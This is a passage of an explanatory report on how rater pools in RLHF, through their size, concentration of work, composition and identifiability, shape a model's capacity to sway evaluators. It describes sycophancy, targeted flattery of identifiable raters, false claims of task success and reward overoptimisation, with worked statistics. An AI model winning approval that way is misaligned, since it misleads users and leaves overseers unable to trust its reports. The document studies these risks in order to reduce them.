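# How the size and make-up of a rater pool affect a model's ability to sway its evaluators

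## How ratings train a model, and what it means to sway a rater

Companies that build AI chatbots ask people to judge what the chatbots write. They use these judgements to train the next version of the model and to decide whether it is good enough to release. Anyone who judges outputs is a rater (papers also say annotator, labeler or evaluator), and the raters whose judgements feed one training run or one evaluation form a rater pool. Raters may be hired workers, ordinary users or other AI models, called AI judges. A model rewarded for approval during training can win it by doing the task well, or by flattering and misleading the raters. The question is whether the size and make-up of the pool affect this, and in particular whether a small, fixed group that the model has information about invites more flattery and deception than a large group whose members keep changing.

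The main method for training a model on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is useful because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form to two research groups that proposed it independently in 2011. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the standard recipe for chatbots came later, with OpenAI's InstructGPT model in 2022. Human comparisons are still used to improve frontier models. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs that crowd workers do to improve its models.

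### From a comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user with a cold writes that their leftover antibiotics will kill the virus and asks how many days to take them. The belief is false, because antibiotics act on bacteria, not viruses. The model produces two responses. The agreeing response calls this a sensible plan, suggests five days and wishes the user a quick recovery. The correcting response explains that the pills will do nothing for a cold, recommends rest and lists the symptoms that would justify seeing a doctor.

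A rater reads both responses and picks one. The correcting response should win, but a rater who shares the misconception may pick the other. So may a rater who knows better but finds the correction cold, and there is evidence that raters sometimes prefer agreement. The training data then records one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert warns in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, that "chosen" means only better than the alternative, and both responses may be wrong. The data also usually leaves out how strongly the rater preferred the chosen response. Some interfaces let raters mark their preference on an eight-point scale, but developers have still reduced it to a win or loss before training.

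The next step turns many such choices into a score. Developers take a copy of the language model, make it output a single number instead of text, and train it to predict which response raters chose. This copy is the reward model. It usually rests on an assumption called the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a rater picks response A over response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

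$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If six raters in ten pick the agreeing response, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in that response's favour. The division over antibiotics is visible in the raw votes, but the reward model has only a higher score for the agreeing response.

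The reward model also has to score responses to prompts that no rater saw, so it relies on features that chosen responses tended to share. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes how it can learn a rule of thumb that agreement is good. A preference for agreement that raters showed when judging answers about antibiotics can then affect the model's answers about tax or chess.

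Last, developers train the chatbot itself. Researchers call it the policy, because they treat it as a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting policy. In the idealised form that Shapira and colleagues use, the end point is

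$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* a response, *r* its score, and β stands for how hard the developer pushes for reward. Say the starting policy gives the agreeing response 30% of the time and the correcting one 70%. With β = 1 and the gap of 0.41, agreement rises to 39%. With β = 5 it reaches 76%, and with β = 10 it reaches 96%. So a six-to-four split among raters can end as near-uniform behaviour in the model, and nobody along the way asked for a chatbot that endorses false beliefs.

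None of this applies when a program can check the answer, such as by running code through a set of tests, because developers can then leave out the raters. No such program exists for advice to a person with a cold, so the raters in the pool decide what counts as good.

### Ratings from users, and ratings that only evaluate

Users of a live chatbot usually see one response rather than a pair, and occasionally press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers can train on these ratings too. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's chatbot, which users leave on roughly one message in a thousand. They trained a reward model to predict the probability that a response would get a "Love" reaction, then trained the policy on that score together with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Other methods need no reward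 model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used one such method, which learns from separate good and bad examples rather than pairs. The developer collects rated conversations with the current policy, updates the policy on them, and repeats.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, describe turning users' responses to a coding model into reward signals and shipping a new version as often as every five hours.

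In the antibiotics case, training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings changes who judges the response. A hired rater reads a stranger's question and may have no stake in the answer. The user who rates the response is the person with the false belief, and has just learned from the correction that their plan was a mistake. Rating can be called author-coupled when the person who writes the prompt also rates the response. This is common in hired work too, because raters often hold a conversation with the model and choose between two replies at each turn. Lambert reports a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether someone else should do the rating to avoid sycophancy. This is difficult in practice because the conversation has to continue in real time, and it can't continue until the second person has chosen a reply.

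Some ratings are never used for training. On the public website LMArena, visitors send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better response, and the votes are used to rank models on a leaderboard. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but LMArena leaves those votes out of the ranking. Companies run similar comparisons privately. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes giving a candidate model to a small number of users before launch and looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how they use the model.

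Ratings used only for evaluation don't change a model's parameters, but they can still select for approval. A developer who tries ten versions and releases the one users liked best has optimised for being liked, though more slowly than an algorithm would. LMArena tells its voters that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained". The raters in an evaluation therefore need the same scrutiny as the raters in training.

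### Winning approval without merit

To sway a rather here means to get a better rating than the work deserves. Sycophancy, the best-known form, means agreeing with or flattering a person at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. (Shapira and colleagues define it more narrowly for their mathematics, as the model endorsing a false belief signalled in the prompt.) A model can sway raters without intending to, because training makes text that scored well more likely. If praise for a bad plan scored well, the model will praise bad plans more often. The information a model needs to sway a rater depends on how widely raters share the weakness involved.

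Some weaknesses are close to universal. A person reading a chat window cannot see whether an assistant really booked the flight it says it booked, so a false report of success can please anybody. Williams and colleagues distinguish such limits, which affect all users equally, from vulnerabilities that only some users have. Another universal limit is that raters judge an answer before they see its results. The rater of the antibiotics answer gives a rating today, before finding out that the cold will last another week. An error that most raters in a pool make in the same direction is a shared bias. A model can exploit one without any information about the rater, because the same behaviour works on nearly everybody and the reward model, which combines the whole pool's ratings, already rewards it.

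Other weaknesses are shared only by a group of raters. Raters who grew up where doctors prescribed antibiotics for every cold may all mark down a response that says antibiotics don't treat colds. Working conditions can also create such a group. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters under the same sustained strain may shift their judgements together, and that quality checks based on agreement between raters do not remove the resulting bias. If the group supplies most of the ratings, its error has the same effect as one shared by every rater. If the group is a minority, endorsing antibiotics to everyone would lose more approval than it gained. Endorsing them then gains approval overall only if something in the prompt suggests that the rater belongs to the group, such as a dialect, a local brand name for the pills or a mention of where the person lives. A policy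 can learn to agree when that cue is present and correct the mistake otherwise. This is targeted influence, which means behaving differently towards particular raters or kinds of rater because that wins their approval.

An individual bias is peculiar to one person. Suppose one rater in a pool of a hundred always picks the response that contains a proverb, and the other ninety-nine have no preference. If they all judge the same number of comparisons, a response with a proverb wins 50.5% of the time, and the reward gap is a negligible 0.02. If that rater judges 40% of the comparisons, it wins 70% of the time and the gap is 0.85, about twice the gap when six raters in ten picked the agreeing response. In the second case, the model can earn more reward on average by including proverbs, without any information about who is rating, because one person's taste has shifted the preference of the pool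 as a whole.

When the rating work is spread evenly, a model needs information to exploit the rater who loves proverbs. An ordinary reward model sees the prompt and the response but not the rater's name, so the prompt has to carry some sign of who will do the rating, and the training data has to include enough of that person's ratings to link the sign to the taste. A capable model may be able to skip the second requirement by guessing the taste from the message itself. If people generally prefer replies that echo their own style and opinions, a model that learns to mirror the user will appeal to each person, including people who never rated anything during training. The whole pool then shares the same weakness, even though the flattery differs from one reader to the next, so the number of raters alone doesn't determine how easily a model can sway them.

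### Five properties of a rater pool

Someone who has to build a pool, or judge one, can vary five things about it.

Size is the number of people whose ratings count. Concentration of work is how unevenly they share the job. It can be expressed as the effective number of raters, which is one divided by the sum of the squares of each rater's share of the work. Twelve people with equal shares have an effective number of 12. Five hundred people also have an effective number of about 12 if ten of them do 90% of the work in equal parts. Composition is who the raters are, including their languages, professions, opinions and working conditions, and it determines which errors they are likely to have in common.

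Identifiability depends on what the model receives about a rater before it responds, such as a name, a stored profile or the rater's own messages. This differs from everyday anonymity, because a company may have a contractor's passport on file while the model receives only the contractor's question about antibiotics. LMArena hides the models' identities from voters, but each voter writes the prompt, so the models receive a sample of the voter's own words. Rotation is the replacement of raters over time, either between rounds of training or continuously.

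These properties often occur together, so it is easy to attribute the effect of one to another. But they can occur separately, as four invented pools show.

| Pool | Size | Concentration | Composition | Identifiability | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve pharmacists compare answers to strangers' questions | Small | Even | One profession | Low | None |
| The same twelve write the questions and rate the answers | Small | Even | One profession | High | None |
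| Two million users of a chatbot that keeps a profile of each | Very large | Fairly even | Mixed | High | Constant |
| Five hundred contractors, ten of whom do most of the work | Large | Heavy | Mixed | Low | Monthly, except for the ten |

The first two pools differ only in the information the model has about its rater. The two million users are a large, changing pool, but the model has more information about each of them than about the twelve pharmacists in the first row. The pharmacists would catch the error about antibiotics every time, though they may share a professional leaning that a mixed crowd would not.

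### What kinds of evidence bear on the question

The cleanest test would train the same model several times, change one property of the rater pool each time, and measure how sycophantic each resulting model was. No published experiment appears to have done this for pool size, so the answer has to come from several kinds of partial evidence. Researchers can use mathematical theory to trace how a bias in ratings passes into the reward and then into the policy, though real raters may not satisfy its assumptions. They can also test a trained model on new raters, whose judgements were not used in training, and see whether these raters approve of its answers as much as the original raters did. Lower approval suggests that the model fits its original raters too closely, but similar approval is harder to interpret because it would also appear if both groups had the same bias.

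Simulations allow full control over who is vulnerable and what cues the model receives, but they replace people with programs. Persuasion experiments use real people and test whether personal information helps an AI model change their minds, but the models have usually not trained on the people they are trying to persuade. Other evidence comes from incidents in which a company released a model that flattered its users and later published an explanation. These incidents involve real training at full scale, but with several things changed at once and no comparison group.

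## Counting the raters behind a model

Developers rarely describe their rater pools fully in one place, which makes it hard to compare models by pool. The number of raters may be in an appendix and the recruitment method in a footnote, while the amount of work each rater did may not be reported at all.

The raters behind a model are easy to miscount, as the assistant that Anthropic described in 2022, a forerunner of its Claude models, shows. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data, and that around 30 "select" workers regularly received high-priority tasks. It also reports that 143 people answered a survey about their backgrounds, 28 of them select workers and 115 from the general group. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang,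 Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists 115 annotators for this dataset in a table of public datasets. That figure matches the number of general workers in the survey and omits the select workers. It is also nearly six times the number of workers who produced most of the data.

A count of raters also needs to specify what work they did. Some contractors compare a model's answers, others write example answers for it to imitate, and others only evaluate the finished model. The count needs a date too, because pools change during a project. Bai and colleagues warn that they did not hold their pool fixed.

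Finally, a developer may have trained on ratings that other organisations collected. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers disclose, notes that Meta trained Llama 2's reward models on a mix of its own comparisons and public data, including Anthropic's. The 20 busy workers at Anthropic therefore also had some influence on a competitor's model.

### Five early pools

The best-documented rater pools date from 2020 to 2023 and may not resemble those behind current models. In 2020 OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. A year later it built WebGPT, which searched the web and answered questions with references (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant followed in 2022. Safe RLHF, from 2023, trained a chatbot on separate scores for helpfulness and harm.

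Several of these projects hired through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, or Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which pays people for small online tasks. Scale AI, Surge AI and Lionbridge are companies that supply annotators.

| Project | Raters | Share done by the busiest | Recruitment | Screening | Contact with researchers | Conversed with the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summariser, 2020 | At least 21, who answered a survey | Not reported | Upwork, Scale AI, Lionbridge | Paid training, then a minimum speed and agreement with researchers | Shared chat room, office hours, some video calls | No |
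| WebGPT, 2021 | 56 | Top 5: about 50% | 10 from Upwork, 46 from Surge AI | Paid trial of a few hours; researchers checked the work | Detailed instructions, agreement checks, surveys | No |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 40 | Not reported | Upwork, Scale AI | Test on sensitive content and agreement with researchers | Shared chat room | No, but they wrote some of the prompts |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | At least 143, who answered a survey | Roughly 20: about 80% | MTurk, Upwork | Spot checks of their writing | Daily Slack messages with select workers | Yes |
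| Safe RLHF, 2023 | 70, from about 200 candidates | Not reported | A local annotation firm | 90% accuracy against researchers' answers | Mainly through the firm's quality-control team | No |

Only two of the five projects reported how much of the work their busiest raters did, and in both cases a few people did most of it. Four of the projects screened candidates by comparing their judgements with the researchers' own, which may leave a pool of raters who make similar mistakes. Anthropic instead looked for people who wrote well and held interesting conversations, guessing that they would also judge well.

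Anthropic's workers were also the only raters who wrote a message, chose between two replies and continued the conversation from the one they preferred. A small group of busy workers therefore gave the model samples of their own writing along with their ratings. In WebGPT, by contrast, most questions came from a Reddit forum, and raters compared finished answers. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from customers, and OpenAI hired another group of raters to test the model on people who had supplied no training data.

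### The effective number of raters

Knowing that five people did half the work is more useful than knowing that 56 people took part, but it is hard to compare with a statement that 20 people did 80%. The effective number of raters puts both on one scale. If rater *i* did a share *p* of the work, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The sum in the denominator is the chance that two judgements picked at random from the data came from the same person.

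Published reports don't give every rater's share, so an exact figure is out of reach. They do allow an upper limit. Suppose the *k* busiest raters did a share *s* of the work and *m* others did the rest. The effective number is highest when everyone within each group did the same amount, because any inequality raises the sum of squares. This gives

$$N_{\text{eff}} \le \frac{1}{\dfrac{s^2}{k} + \dfrac{(1-s)^2}{m}}$$

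For WebGPT, *k* is 5, *s* is 0.5 and *m* is 51. Each of the top five would have done 10% of the work, so together they contribute 5 × 0.10², or 0.05, to the sum. Each of the other 51 would have done about 0.98%, and together they contribute 0.0049. The total is 0.0549 and its reciprocal is about 18, so the 56 contractors amounted to at most 18 equally active ones.

The true effective number could be much lower. If one contractor had done 46% of the work and the other 55 about 1% each, the top five would still have done half, but the effective number would be below 5. Many contractors seem to have done little. Nakano and colleagues ran three surveys of everyone who had completed at least 32 tasks and received 41 responses in total, or about 14 per survey.

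The limit could be higher, because the 50% figure covers both the roughly 6,200 demonstrations of how to answer a question and the roughly 21,500 comparisons. If the top five produced every demonstration, and each demonstration and comparison counts as one item, they made only about 36% of the comparisons, and the limit for comparisons alone would be about 30. Reporting the shares for comparisons separately would settle this.

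For Anthropic's assistant, *k* is about 20 and *s* about 0.8, but *m* is unknown. If the top 20 people shared their 80% equally, each did 4%, and together they contribute 20 × 0.04², or 0.032. If a very large number of people did the remaining 20%, their contribution is close to zero, so the limit is 1/0.032, or about 31.3. Assuming that 100 equally active people did the remaining 20% instead would lower the limit only slightly, to 30.9.

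Bai and colleagues also give figures for a second estimate that covers only the select workers. About half of these 30 came from MTurk and half from Upwork, but the MTurk half made 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week. Even if everyone within each half did the same amount, the effective number of raters would have been between 20 and 22.

### Why headcount misleads

If the WebGPT project had hired another 51 occasional contractors and split the same half of the work among all 102, the headcount would have nearly doubled, from 56 to 107, but the upper limit on the effective number of raters would have risen only from 18 to 19. As long as five people did half the work, the effective number could not have exceeded 20, however many occasional raters were added.

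This matters because each judgement counts equally in training, so a person who makes ten times as many has ten times the influence. If one rater loves proverbs and nobody else in the pool cares about them, that rater would barely change the result as one of WebGPT's occasional contractors, but would make responses with proverbs win 55% of the time as one of the top five, with 10% of the work, even though the headcount is 56 in both cases.

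The effective number doesn't account for whether raters agree, so 30 equally active raters who all believe that antibiotics cure colds still count as 30. A single figure for a whole dataset can also hide a narrow pool on one subject. If a developer has 200 equally active raters but sends every medical question to the same pharmacist, the effective number is 200 overall but 1 for medicine, and a model could learn that pharmacist's tastes from the medical questions alone. The effective number should therefore also be calculated separately for each subject and language.

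### Collections that spread the work

A rater pool can be broad in practice as well as by headcount. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. The researchers asked each person for six conversations and received 8,011 in all, about five per person. Nobody could dominate a collection run this way, so the effective number of raters should be fairly close to the headcount.

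The recruitment also limited how much any one country could dominate the pool. For the United Kingdom and the United States, Kirk and colleagues used samples of 300 people matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world they ran 33 separate national studies with quotas, because workers from the countries most active on Prolific would otherwise have filled the places. The sample still leaned white, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so wages for the whole pool came to roughly £16,000.

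Community Alignment, the Meta dataset that Zhang and colleagues released, is larger, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, hired through a data-labelling platform. The median annotator made 67 comparisons and the mean was about 65, whereas a few very busy people would usually pull the mean well above the median. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so outsiders can see where raters disagree.

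Raters in both projects conversed with models, so spreading the work did not remove author-coupled rating. PRISM also links each person's ratings to a detailed profile under a pseudonym. This link makes the pool easy to examine, but *PRISM-X* (2026) also uses it to study how to fine-tune models to individual people's preferences. So a record that helps an auditor count raters can also help a model adapt to those raters if a developer uses it in training.

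Both collections are research datasets and don't show how companies train their main products. Chalkidis found no sign that the major developers had put similar ideas about broad participation into practice.

### What developers disclose now

In a survey last updated in September 2025, Chalkidis checked the public documents for six families of models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) for answers to the same ten questions. Only the early documents for GPT, Claude and Llama gave detailed answers, and later documents for these families gave much less detail. The survey found no information about the number or backgrounds of annotators for recent models. As early as 2023, Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but not how many people made them.

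Secrecy is one possible reason. Chalkidis also suggests that developers now write mainly about new capabilities, that their methods for collecting human feedback may have changed too little to report, and that AI-generated data has replaced much of the human data. Even if it has, developers may still use human raters. Anthropic's report on Claude 3 described several outside platforms that manage its data workers, whose tasks included choosing preferred outputs, and its May 2025 report on Claude 4 included a similar statement.

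Outside suppliers make counting harder. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as costing about $500,000 and delivering data in weekly batches over six weeks. The customer and the supplier agree on detailed instructions, and the supplier organises the workers. Customers often discard more of the early batches than of later ones because of quality problems. Some workers' judgements may therefore never reach the model, and those workers should be left out of the effective number. A developer that receives comparisons without worker codes can't calculate that number.

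A rater pool that looks broad overall could be very narrow in specialist subjects. Lambert reports that customers must book weeks ahead for work in high-demand areas such as mathematical reasoning and coding. When raters are this scarce, each is likely to do a large share of the work in their subject. Outsiders have almost no way to check this from public documents. Lambert also reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

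A useful disclosure could be short. It might begin like this, with invented figures: "Between March and May, 212 people made the 90,000 comparisons that we used in training. The busiest ten made 31% of them, and the effective number of raters was 64." A developer should add the same figures for each major subject and language, and identify any ratings that came from other datasets or from AI judges. It should also say how it recruited and screened people, whether they wrote the prompts they rated, what information about them the model received, and whether any of them also evaluated the finished model.

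The developer doesn't need names to calculate the shares, only worker codes that stay the same throughout a project, and it can publish the shares without the codes. Backgrounds need more care, especially in a small pool where a few details could identify someone. *compar:IA* (2026) proposes optional, broad categories, rather than detailed profiles, for the French government's public website for comparing models. Contracts may prevent a developer from publishing the ratings themselves, since Lambert notes that suppliers' default terms often forbid customers to release what they buy. A developer could still ask for the right to publish a headcount and a list of shares, which would reveal none of the data.

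## Choosing how many raters to use

Adding raters reduces the effect of errors peculiar to individuals, and the first few dozen raters provide most of that benefit. It does not reduce errors that the whole pool shares, and it may not help at all if the model being evaluated can identify who is rating. A small statistical model makes these claims precise. Studies of rater agreement can be used to estimate some of its parameters, but not the size of the shared error.

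### What averaging removes

Suppose several raters each give a numerical score to a reply to the user who wants to treat a cold with antibiotics. Rater *i*'s score for response *y* is the sum of three terms:

$$\text{score}_i(y) = q(y) + s(y) + b_i(y)$$

Here *q* is the true quality of the response, *s* is the shared bias and *b* is the rater's individual bias. For example, a confident reply has a positive *s* if everyone in the pool trusts a confident tone, while a reply containing a proverb has a positive *b* only for the rater who loves proverbs.

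Averaging the scores of *n* raters leaves quality and shared bias as they were, but the individual biases partly cancel. If those biases are independent of each other and equally spread out, the variance of the remaining error is

$$\sigma_{\text{error}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{shared}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{individual}}^2}{n}$$

Using ten raters instead of one removes 90% of the variance due to individual bias, and using a hundred removes 99%. Adding raters does not reduce the bias they share, so the error cannot fall below the level set by that shared bias.

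Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found such a floor in a panel of AI judges. They gave 32 models three tests of language inference, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The panel's combined answers matched the spread of human answers about as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 independent human labels would. By their extrapolation, adding any number of similar models would raise this only to between 2.4 and 4.0 labels. People may share fewer errors than AI models do, but the study can't test this because it uses human answers as the standard, so an error that most people make would count as correct.

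Developers rarely pay many people to score the same response. For OpenAI's summariser, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). Most of the averaging then happens in the reward model, which learns from different people's judgements of similar responses. When some raters label more than others, the effective number of raters replaces *n* in the formula.

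### What selection does to the errors

Individual errors that average out to zero over all responses can still do harm, because training favours high-scoring responses, and those scores are more likely to be inflated by error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Taller candidates tend to be more skilled, but the tallest will usually be less skilled than their height suggests.

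The simplest kind of selection is best-of-*N* sampling, in which the model writes *N* responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with averages of zero, the expected score of the winner is

$$c_N\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{quality}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2}$$

where *c* is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that under these assumptions a high score divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances. The expected unearned part of the winner's score is therefore

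$$c_N\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{error}}^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{quality}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2}}$$

With 100 candidate replies to the antibiotics question, *c* is about 2.51. This example uses invented standard deviations of 1 for quality, 1 for individual bias and 0.3 for shared bias.

| Equally active raters | Error variance | True quality of the winner | Unearned part of its score |
|---|---|---|---|
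| 1 | 1.090 | 1.73 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 0.290 | 2.21 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 0.115 | 2.37 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 2.40 | 0.22 |

With one rater, more than half of the winning score is unearned. Adding four raters removes about two thirds of the unearned part, but going from 40 raters to 1,000 only reduces it from 0.27 to 0.22. Halving the shared bias in the pool of 40 would reduce it to 0.12. Once a pool has a few dozen equally active raters, money is better spent on people with different biases than on more people of the same kind.

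The unearned part also grows when the work is concentrated among fewer raters. In the example, it would have been 0.26 if WebGPT's 56 contractors had all done the same amount. Because they didn't, their effective number was at most 18, which raises the unearned part to at least 0.34.

Harder selection multiplies every entry in the last two columns by the same factor. Choosing among 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raises *c* to about 3.85, which increases the unearned part for 40 raters from 0.27 to 0.42. A pool large enough for mild training may therefore be too small for intense training.

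### When the model knows who is rating

Averaging protects the developer only if a response has to score well with the pool as a whole. If the model receives the rater's name with each prompt and has learned from earlier ratings what that person likes, it can give each rater whichever of the 100 candidates that rater will score highest. The other raters' opinions don't affect the choice, so *n* is 1 again and the unearned part goes back up to 1.89. This is true for a pool of any size, because the model can do the same for every member.

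A large pool loses much of its benefit if the model can partly predict raters' individual biases. Suppose a cue in the prompt, such as the rater's dialect, predicts a quarter of the variance in individual bias, and so many raters share each cue that the other three quarters average out. The error variance is then 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, and the unearned part is 0.74, which is worse than the 0.64 for five raters whom the model knows nothing about.

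A large pool makes it harder for the model to learn each rater's tastes. If five raters split 20,000 comparisons evenly, the model can learn from 4,000 judgements by each of them, but if a thousand raters do, it has only 20 from each. A large pool helps less if raters with the same dialect or profession have similar tastes, because the model can then learn about one of them from the others. The calculation doesn't show how far real models use such cues, which would have to be tested.

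### Where the calculation fails

Under the assumptions above, selecting harder always improves the true quality of the winner, even if its score improves faster. Gao and colleagues found that this isn't always so. Human labels were too expensive for their experiment, so they used a large reward model as an artificial rater and defined true quality as its score. They had it judge 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on most of those judgements, and then optimised a policy against the smaller models. True quality rose at first and then fell. They conclude that either the errors had a different distribution or another mechanism was involved.

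The antibiotics question suggests one such mechanism. Endorsing the user's plan makes a reply worse, but also more popular if the raters share the user's misconception. Quality and error are then not independent, and strong selection can favour the worse replies. Normal distributions also make huge errors extremely rare, but a model's false report that it has booked a flight may fool every rater completely, and one such response could beat 99 honest ones. In both cases the table understates the danger, and adding raters of the same kind wouldn't reduce it.

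Reward models also add errors of their own. The artificial rater in Gao's experiment was perfectly consistent and right by definition, but optimisation still exploited the reward models trained on its judgements because they had learned those judgements imperfectly. More comparisons generally helped, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Forty people who make a thousand comparisons each could therefore be a better basis for training than a thousand people who make one each.

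The calculation also assumes that there is a single true quality for the raters to perceive. If half the users want a two-line answer about antibiotics and the other half want a full explanation, the average may not match what anyone wants, and adding raters will only estimate that average more precisely. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, show that standard reward training recovers a rater's preferences if the rater chooses as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. When that assumption is wrong, the resulting policy can be badly tuned, and they suggest that a pool with diverse views could cause this.

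### What agreement between raters measures

A developer can't observe shared or individual bias directly, but can observe how often raters agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of comparisons on which two raters pick the same response, which was 72% in the summarisation project. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on one subset of the data. With the numbers in the worked example, two raters would agree on about 67% of random pairs. To get 72%, the standard deviation of individual bias would have to be about 0.8, so the example's invented value of 1 is not far off for this task.

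Raters who choose at random between two responses still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

If chance agreement is 50%, 72% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44. The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters check replies for medical errors and each passes 90% of them. They would agree 82% of the time even if each chose which replies to pass at random, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17.

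Kappa can be low even in carefully collected preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports values of 0.268 and 0.389 for two public datasets, using a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, while outright errors in the responses played a part in 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. Disagreements over matters like length pose a greater risk of targeted influence than careless ratings would. A rater's preference for short answers will probably persist, so a model can learn to exploit it, which it can't do with random slips.

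The same study found that ordinary reward models scored one response above the other by about as much when raters were split as when they agreed, even when the models were trained on every rater's label rather than just the majority's.

Asking several people about the same item makes the result more repeatable. If the correlation between single raters is ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

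$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Reliability here means how closely that average would match the average from another *k* raters of the same kind. In *PainterBench* (2026), Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender had crowd workers rate the creativity of drawings made by AI models. Single raters agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Putting 0.25 into the formula with 12 raters gives 0.80, which matches the reliability the study reports for its averages of 12 ratings.

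Majority votes on comparisons bring a similar gain. On the part of the summarisation data with enough shared comparisons, taking the majority answer of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each labeler independently had a 72% chance of matching the researchers on every comparison, the majority would have matched them 81% of the time. The shortfall could come from shared errors, from comparisons so close that extra votes hardly help, or from the researchers' own inconsistency, but the figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

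### Why raters who agree can still be easy to sway

In the statistical model, the correlation between two raters' scores is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_{\text{quality}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{shared}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{quality}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{shared}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{individual}}^2}$$

Shared bias appears next to quality in the numerator, so it raises agreement just as real insight does. In the worked example, the correlation is 0.52. If we swap two of the values, so that quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 and shared bias has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is still 0.52. Every other measure of agreement within the pool, including percentage agreement, kappa and reliability, also stays the same. But with a thousand raters and 100 candidates, the unearned part of the winner's score rises from 0.22 to 2.40.

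Procedures that raise agreement don't necessarily reduce shared bias either. Stiennon and colleagues report that the researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can reveal a mistake that one person missed, but it can also spread the most persuasive person's opinion, and agreement rises in both cases. Training raters to agree with the researchers carries a similar risk. In the same project, excluding the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model.

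Agreement also depends on which responses the raters compare. Labelers agreed with researchers from about 85% of the time, for the best labelers on the easiest comparisons, down to about 65%, for the least proficient on the hardest, which were between two outputs of the same trained policy. Agreement rates measured only before training may therefore not apply to the trained model's outputs.

Developers often judge reward models by accuracy, the share of comparisons on which the model picks the same response as the raters. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) optimised policies against many reward models and found that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to very different results. In one set of trials the true score hardly dropped under strong optimisation, and in another it fell noticeably for nearly all of the reward models.

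*PainterBench* gives an example of a scorer that relied on a shortcut. Scores from an existing program for rating creativity correlated at 0.80 with human ratings of human drawings. On drawings by AI models, the program's scores correlated at 0.86 with the amount of ink on the canvas. A model trained to maximize this program's scores could probably have done well by covering the canvas with ink.

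A developer needs a standard from outside the pool to find out whether raters are hard to sway. For medical advice, doctors could write pleasant replies that contain known errors, and the developer could count how often raters choose these over correct but less pleasant replies.

### Dividing a budget between items and raters

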